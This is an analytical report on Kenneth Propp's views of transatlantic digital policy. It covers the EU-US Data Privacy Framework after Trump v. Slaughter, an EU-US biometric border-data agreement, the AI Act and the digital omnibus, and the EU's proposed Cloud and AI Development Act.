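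The Supreme Court moved a long way in that direction on June 29, 2026, when it ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, as Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* reports. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' promises under the framework. Schrems's organisation, noyb, called on the European Commission to withdraw the adequacy decision. Its *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* also argues that the review court's independence rests only on an order that President Trump can change at any time.

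*Slaughter* leaves open whether the review court is independent. The Supreme Court struck down a limit that Congress had placed on the president, whereas the executive branch imposed the review court's rules on itself, so the *Nixon* argument may still hold. But European judges may not be reassured by these rules, because the president can lift them.

Changes at the Oversight Board have weakened another safeguard. The Board has to re-certify the review court every year, according to Fortune (2025). In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left one member and no quorum, as Just Security reports. Two of the three sued, and in July 2025 the D.C. Circuit suspended a lower court's order in the case, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026, when James (2026) warned in *Court Should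 Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that it could affect other agencies. The General Court had counted the Board among several layers of oversight, along with inspectors general and congressional committees, according to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*. Losing the Board would therefore weaken the framework's defence but not necessarily defeat it.

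The framework remains in force, with more than 3,700 participating organisations. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that officials on both sides expected *Slaughter* to have no practical effect. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, had nevertheless asked the Commission to review the framework. Latombe's appeal was pending, and Schrems was preparing a new challenge.

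### Biometric data at the border

Propp wrote in *Negotiating an EU-US biometric information-sharing agreement* (March 2026) that the removals at the Oversight Board and the Federal Trade Commission had undermined European confidence in American privacy institutions. The paper is mainly about a separate proposal by the US Department of Homeland Security to check travellers against fingerprint and other biometric databases in all 43 countries whose citizens can visit without a visa, including 24 EU member states. A match would automatically send the stored data to the department. The EU has never before agreed to share personal data on this scale for another country's border control.

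The department expects routine checks under the agreement and wants to use the data for related law enforcement, while the Commission describes the exchange as "non-systematic". The EU wants access to American databases in return, and human involvement in decisions that seriously affect a traveller. It would let the department keep data only on people who appear to pose a continuing risk.

Propp recommends building on existing agreements. The earlier agreements on serious crime could be a model for the technical connections, and the umbrella agreement could supply privacy rules. He also suggests requiring data use to be necessary and proportionate, as the United States accepted in the Data Privacy Framework. These suggestions are practical, but he offers less on the "effective remedy" that the EU also wants for travellers. A right to sue in US courts would probably need a new statute, which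 he expects Congress to resist. The Court of Justice has not yet decided whether a special tribunal like the review court is good enough.

He thought the American goal of finishing everything by the end of 2026 was too ambitious, and suggested completing the EU-wide framework first and the 24 national agreements afterwards. By late September the Commission had negotiated a framework, according to the European Parliament's *Enhanced Border Security Partnership* (2026), but the Parliament and the Council still had to approve it. Biometric Update had reported in July that some governments had "substantial concerns" about how long the United States could keep the data and who else could receive it. In *The EU is about to sell our most sensitive data* (2026), EDRi accused the Commission of giving in to excessive American demands in a leaked draft.

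## What does he argue about EU rules for AI and cloud services?

Kenneth Propp has supported the basic design of the EU's AI law since the European Commission proposed it in 2021, and he doubts that loosening it will produce successful European technology companies. He is more wary of the Commission's 2026 plan to restrict foreign cloud providers in sensitive government work, mainly because American companies might be unable to comply with both the plan and US law. He wrote his main articles on AI regulation with Mark MacCarthy, a Brookings Institution fellow who also teaches at Georgetown, so it is hard to tell which of the views in them were originally his. Propp does not appear to have published anything on catastrophic risk from AI or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

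### The AI Act as the Commission proposed it

The April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put strict rules on "high-risk" ones, such as assessing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Developers would have to check that a high-risk system met standards for data quality, accuracy and human oversight before selling it, and then monitor it in use.

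MacCarthy and Propp (2021), in *Machines Learn That Brussels Writes the Rules*, called this structure sound and the proposal "comprehensive and thoughtful". They singled out the checks before sale and the monitoring afterwards as its main innovations. They were less impressed by the bans. The ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places, for example, had exceptions for missing children, terrorist threats and serious crimes, and did not seem to cover searches of recorded footage.

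They mainly criticized the proposal for doing too little for the people AI systems affect and for leaving the largest technology companies "virtually unscathed". The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, addressed some of these objections.

| What they found missing in 2021 | What the 2024 Act does |
|---|---|
| A duty to tell people when an algorithm helps decide whether they get credit, a job or public benefits | Organisations that use high-risk systems for such decisions must tell the people concerned, who can often ask for an explanation |
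| Clear rules on testing for bias | Developers must examine their data for bias, and some organisations must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it |
| Outside review of developers' compliance checks | Most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems still check their own work |
| Rules that reach the largest technology companies | Makers of general-purpose AI models have new duties, but the algorithms behind search, online shopping and ordinary social media feeds are still not on the high-risk list |

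The biggest addition to the draft was the rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, EU governments were a week from settling their position on the draft when ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers then added a section on these models to a nearly finished law. The Act therefore came to cover the largest AI companies for a reason MacCarthy and Propp had not foreseen. Their complaint about self-assessment still applies, because the final law largely kept that system.

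They also looked for ways the United States could cooperate with the EU without copying its law. One was to let American companies certify, under US government supervision, that they met the EU's high-risk criteria, much as they had certified their privacy practices under the Privacy Shield. Another possibility was for each side to accept the other's compliance checks. Both ideas would have made it easier for American companies to sell in Europe while leaving the EU's standards in place.

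### The digital omnibus

An omnibus is a single EU bill that amends several laws at once. In November 2025 the Commission proposed two, one for the AI Act and one for the GDPR and other data laws. The most important change was a delay to the high-risk rules. They would apply by December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, for uses such as education and biometric identification, and by August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. The rules could apply sooner in both cases if the technical standards were ready.

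In *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation* (2025), MacCarthy and Propp judged the AI changes minor because developers of high-risk systems would eventually face the same basic requirements. National authorities could also still act against a dangerous system that complied with the Act. This seems right about the Act's core, but the article gets some details wrong. It gives the delay as 16 or 24 months, but the longer delay is only 12 months because the 2024 Act already gave AI in regulated products until August 2027 to comply. It also assigns the fundamental rights assessment to developers, when the Act assigns it to certain organisations that use their systems.

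More importantly, the article wrongly lists "general-purpose AI systems such as chatbots" among high-risk uses. Under the Act, a chatbot is high-risk only if it has a use on the Act's list, such as screening job applicants, or is a safety component of certain regulated products. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and the company that makes the underlying model has separate duties, but these are not part of the high-risk rules. The mistake makes the delay seem to affect far more of the AI industry than it did.

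MacCarthy and Propp may also have been too relaxed about the Commission's proposal to drop a public registration requirement. Under the 2024 Act, a developer whose system falls in a listed area can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, but must record that claim in a public database. Under the proposal, the developer would only have to document its own assessment. In 2021 the two objected that the public could not review companies' internal checks, and this change would make that problem worse.

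The proposed GDPR changes were more far-reaching. Companies could use personal data to develop AI on the basis of their "legitimate interest", without having to obtain each person's consent. They would also have more freedom to use sensitive data, such as health or religious data. Information would not count as personal data if its holder had no reasonable means of linking it to an individual. MacCarthy and Propp regarded this last change as merely writing a recent Court of Justice judgment into law.

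Max Schrems called the proposals "the biggest attack on Europeans' digital rights in years". MacCarthy and Propp report this without saying whether they agree. Their reassurance about the AI Act does not address his complaint, which is about the GDPR. "Legitimate interest" still requires a company to weigh its purpose against people's rights, so the change would not remove all protection. But many people would lose the chance to refuse before a company used their data.

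EU governments had broadly approved the plan by March 2026, but it was not yet final, according to Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026). The dates in the final law may therefore differ from those the Commission proposed.

### American pressure or European worries?

MacCarthy and Propp disagreed with people who saw the omnibus as a concession to the Trump administration, which had been pressing the EU to weaken its digital rules. They pointed out that the Commission had left alone the two laws the administration disliked most: the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle illegal content. The Commission also opened investigations that month into the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. In December it fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million.

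This is good evidence that the Commission was not simply giving way. It does not rule out American influence on the AI and privacy changes, which large American companies welcomed. But the Commission had its own reasons to act. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, told it in a 2024 report that Europe was failing to build an innovative technology industry.

In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. Breton, a former European commissioner, had championed the Digital Services Act. Propp has written about the visa bans for Lawfare.

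### Would looser rules help European companies?

MacCarthy and Propp thought the Commission was probably trying to solve the wrong problem. They suggested that European technology companies suffer more from a divided single market, weak capital markets and bankruptcy laws that punish failure. They also argued that Europe was copying the less effective half of American policy, because subsidies, tax credits, faster permits and access to energy help American companies more than deregulation does. They suggested that Europe expand measures such as the proposed Industrial Accelerator Act, which would require up to 70 percent of the content of critical products to come from Europe.

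Silicon Continent, a blog on the European economy, takes the opposite view and argues that the AI Act and the GDPR will cause Europe to miss the benefits of AI. Its best example is an American entrepreneur building software that adapts lessons to each pupil. He said he would stay out of Europe because the Act treats such software as high-risk and bans it from detecting pupils' emotions. The blog also cites Draghi's claim that the GDPR has raised data costs for European companies by 20 percent relative to American companies.

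Its comparison of AI models is less convincing. American companies produced 40 large models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and European companies three, but almost none of the AI Act applied that year. Fear of the coming rules may have discouraged some investment, but it can't explain a gap that size. Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, points instead to private investment in AI, which totaled $471 billion in the United States and about $50 billion in EU countries from 2013 to 2024. It adds that Chinese AI companies have flourished under strict and frequently changing rules.

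On balance, the evidence supports MacCarthy and Propp's main point that deregulation alone will not close the gap. The rules may still harm companies, especially small ones that cannot easily afford lawyers. MacCarthy and Propp asked whether regulation affects European companies' decisions to enter or expand in a market, but had no data to answer the question.

### Why the EU wants its own cloud providers

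Cloud companies rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet. European providers' share of their home market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The American companies Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold more than 70 percent of that market.

Propp and Frances Burwell had been writing about this dependence since 2020 in their Atlantic Council work on "digital sovereignty". France then wanted an industrial policy for cloud services, but free-market countries such as Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark resisted. By 2026 most of the sceptics had changed their minds. On June 3 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which includes plans to triple Europe's data centre capacity and new rules for governments that buy cloud services. In *The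 EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), Propp focuses on the buying rules, which would affect American companies most.

One European worry is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law on electronic evidence. It requires companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control when investigators lawfully demand it, even if the data is stored in Europe. Since 2019 the United States and the EU have held occasional talks on an agreement that would let investigators on each side request evidence directly from companies in the other's territory. Propp reports that the talks have stalled under the second Trump administration. The Dutch government cited the CLOUD Act when it blocked an American purchase of the company that runs the country's national ID system.

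Europeans' other worry is a "kill switch", meaning that Washington could order American companies to cut off a European customer. In February 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions over the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Court officials lost access to Visa, Mastercard and services such as Amazon and Airbnb. The episode showed Europeans that American companies would have to obey an order to cut off a customer, though losing a credit card is far less serious than a ministry losing its computer systems.

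### The four levels, and an American company's chances

CADA would sort cloud services into four "assurance levels", with stricter requirements for more sensitive work. Propp cites the Commission's estimates of how many public contracts would fall under each level.

| Level | Main requirement | Estimated share of contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider, its equipment and the data are in the EU | About 70 percent |
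| 2 | The provider can also show that foreign governments cannot obtain the data or cut off the service | 20 percent |
| 3 | No foreign government or company controls the provider | Less than 10 percent |
| 4 | The provider's components are also free of foreign control, and it holds the highest European cybersecurity certificate | About 1 percent |

Propp warns that American law on cyber incidents may conflict with an EU condition for foreign-controlled cloud companies. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), such a company's home country must not require it to report software flaws to its authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. The condition applies to level 1 services, for which a company can assess its own compliance before a national authority reviews the evidence. An American company's Dublin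 subsidiary would therefore have to meet it to provide a level 1 service for a town council's library records, even if the subsidiary already kept European customers' data in Europe.

That condition could matter more than any other part of the scheme. Propp describes the levels as applying mainly to areas such as defence, policing and border control. But the proposal makes level 1 the minimum for other public bodies, so a strict reading could exclude American companies from ordinary government contracts too. The Commission estimates that 70 percent of contracts would need only level 1, which is reassuring for American companies only if they can reach that level.

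Next, a hospital needs a level 2 service for its patient records. The Dublin subsidiary must pay for an independent audit and prove that neither its American parent nor the US government can obtain the records, shut down the service or make it enforce US sanctions. The subsidiary could protect stored records from a CLOUD Act demand by letting only the hospital hold the encryption keys. The parent could still withhold software updates, so the subsidiary would need other safeguards against a shutdown.

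Propp thinks level 2 puts American providers in a difficult position. By contrast, CISPE, an association of cloud providers in Europe, complains in *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* that almost any vendor could reach levels 1 and 2, and that neither deserves to be called "sovereign". The outcome will depend heavily on what auditors accept as proof.

For a police database at level 3, the subsidiary would normally fail because an American company controls it. It would also fail at level 4, which the Commission expects to be used mainly for defence. A European provider could use American chips even at level 4, because the criteria cover software but not hardware.

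### The two exceptions

CADA would let the Commission open level 3 to companies from approved foreign countries. Propp lists three conditions. The country needs an adequacy decision for personal data, must not force providers to give it improper access to other data, and must not be able to make them disrupt their services. The United States currently meets the first through the Data Privacy Framework, but Propp thinks its sanctions law could disqualify it. The proposal has three more conditions that he does not mention. The country must not obstruct the supply of advanced technology, must keep its market open to European cloud companies, and must give them equal access to its government contracts. The United States therefore looks even less likely to be approved than he suggests.

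The other exception applies at every level and would probably help American companies more. It lets a public body choose an unapproved service if no adequate alternative exists. Propp's example is France's Health Data Hub, which stores health records. In 2023 the French data protection authority and courts accepted that only Microsoft could run it, though France has since decided to move it to a French provider. The proposal also allows an exception if a similar tender in the previous year attracted no suitable bidders, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. Since European services may well be more expensive at first, the cost exception could become the most common way around the rules.

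### How serious is the conflict?

Propp finds some irony in the European position. Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain can also compel companies to produce evidence stored abroad. OVHcloud, a French company that hopes to benefit from CADA, says it complies with the CLOUD Act. Canadian prosecutors have also ordered it to supply data. EU sanctions once led an American provider to suspend service to a customer outside the EU.

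These examples show that buying from a European company does not guarantee protection from foreign law. They do less to address the worry about dependence, because Europe relies on American cloud companies far more than the United States relies on European ones, so similar legal powers give Washington much more leverage. A US-EU agreement on electronic evidence would ease the conflict over the CLOUD Act but would do nothing about sanctions.

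He also doubts that CADA will do as much as either side expects. An EU law meant to block the effects of foreign sanctions and a ban on giving foreign investigators certain non-personal data have achieved little. Propp tentatively concluded that CADA might not start another trade fight. The Trump administration had not yet retaliated over Europe's digital laws, and the US government has its own tiered system for approving cloud services, although foreign companies can qualify for its highest level. But he noted that American providers had already taken their concerns to the Commerce Department.

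The Commission's estimates also suggest that CADA would reserve only a modest market for European companies. Levels 3 and 4 together would cover at most about 11 percent of contracts, though these could be unusually large. OVHcloud has said it needs protection from foreign competition in 15 percent of European public procurement to reach a competitive size.

CADA is close to the active industrial policy that Propp and MacCarthy recommended six months earlier, but Propp's own article is mostly about the difficulties CADA would create for American providers. The two positions are compatible, since a government can support its own companies without excluding foreign ones. However, he does not say how Europe could build large cloud companies while American ones keep most of the market.

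Other critics disagree about whether CADA goes too far or not far enough. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, sets out the objections of CCIA, a technology industry association. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) argues that the plan is more likely to preserve the existing market than change it.

CADA is not yet law. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress on November 18, 2026. The law firm Jones Day expects the core of the plan to survive, and its *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for final adoption.
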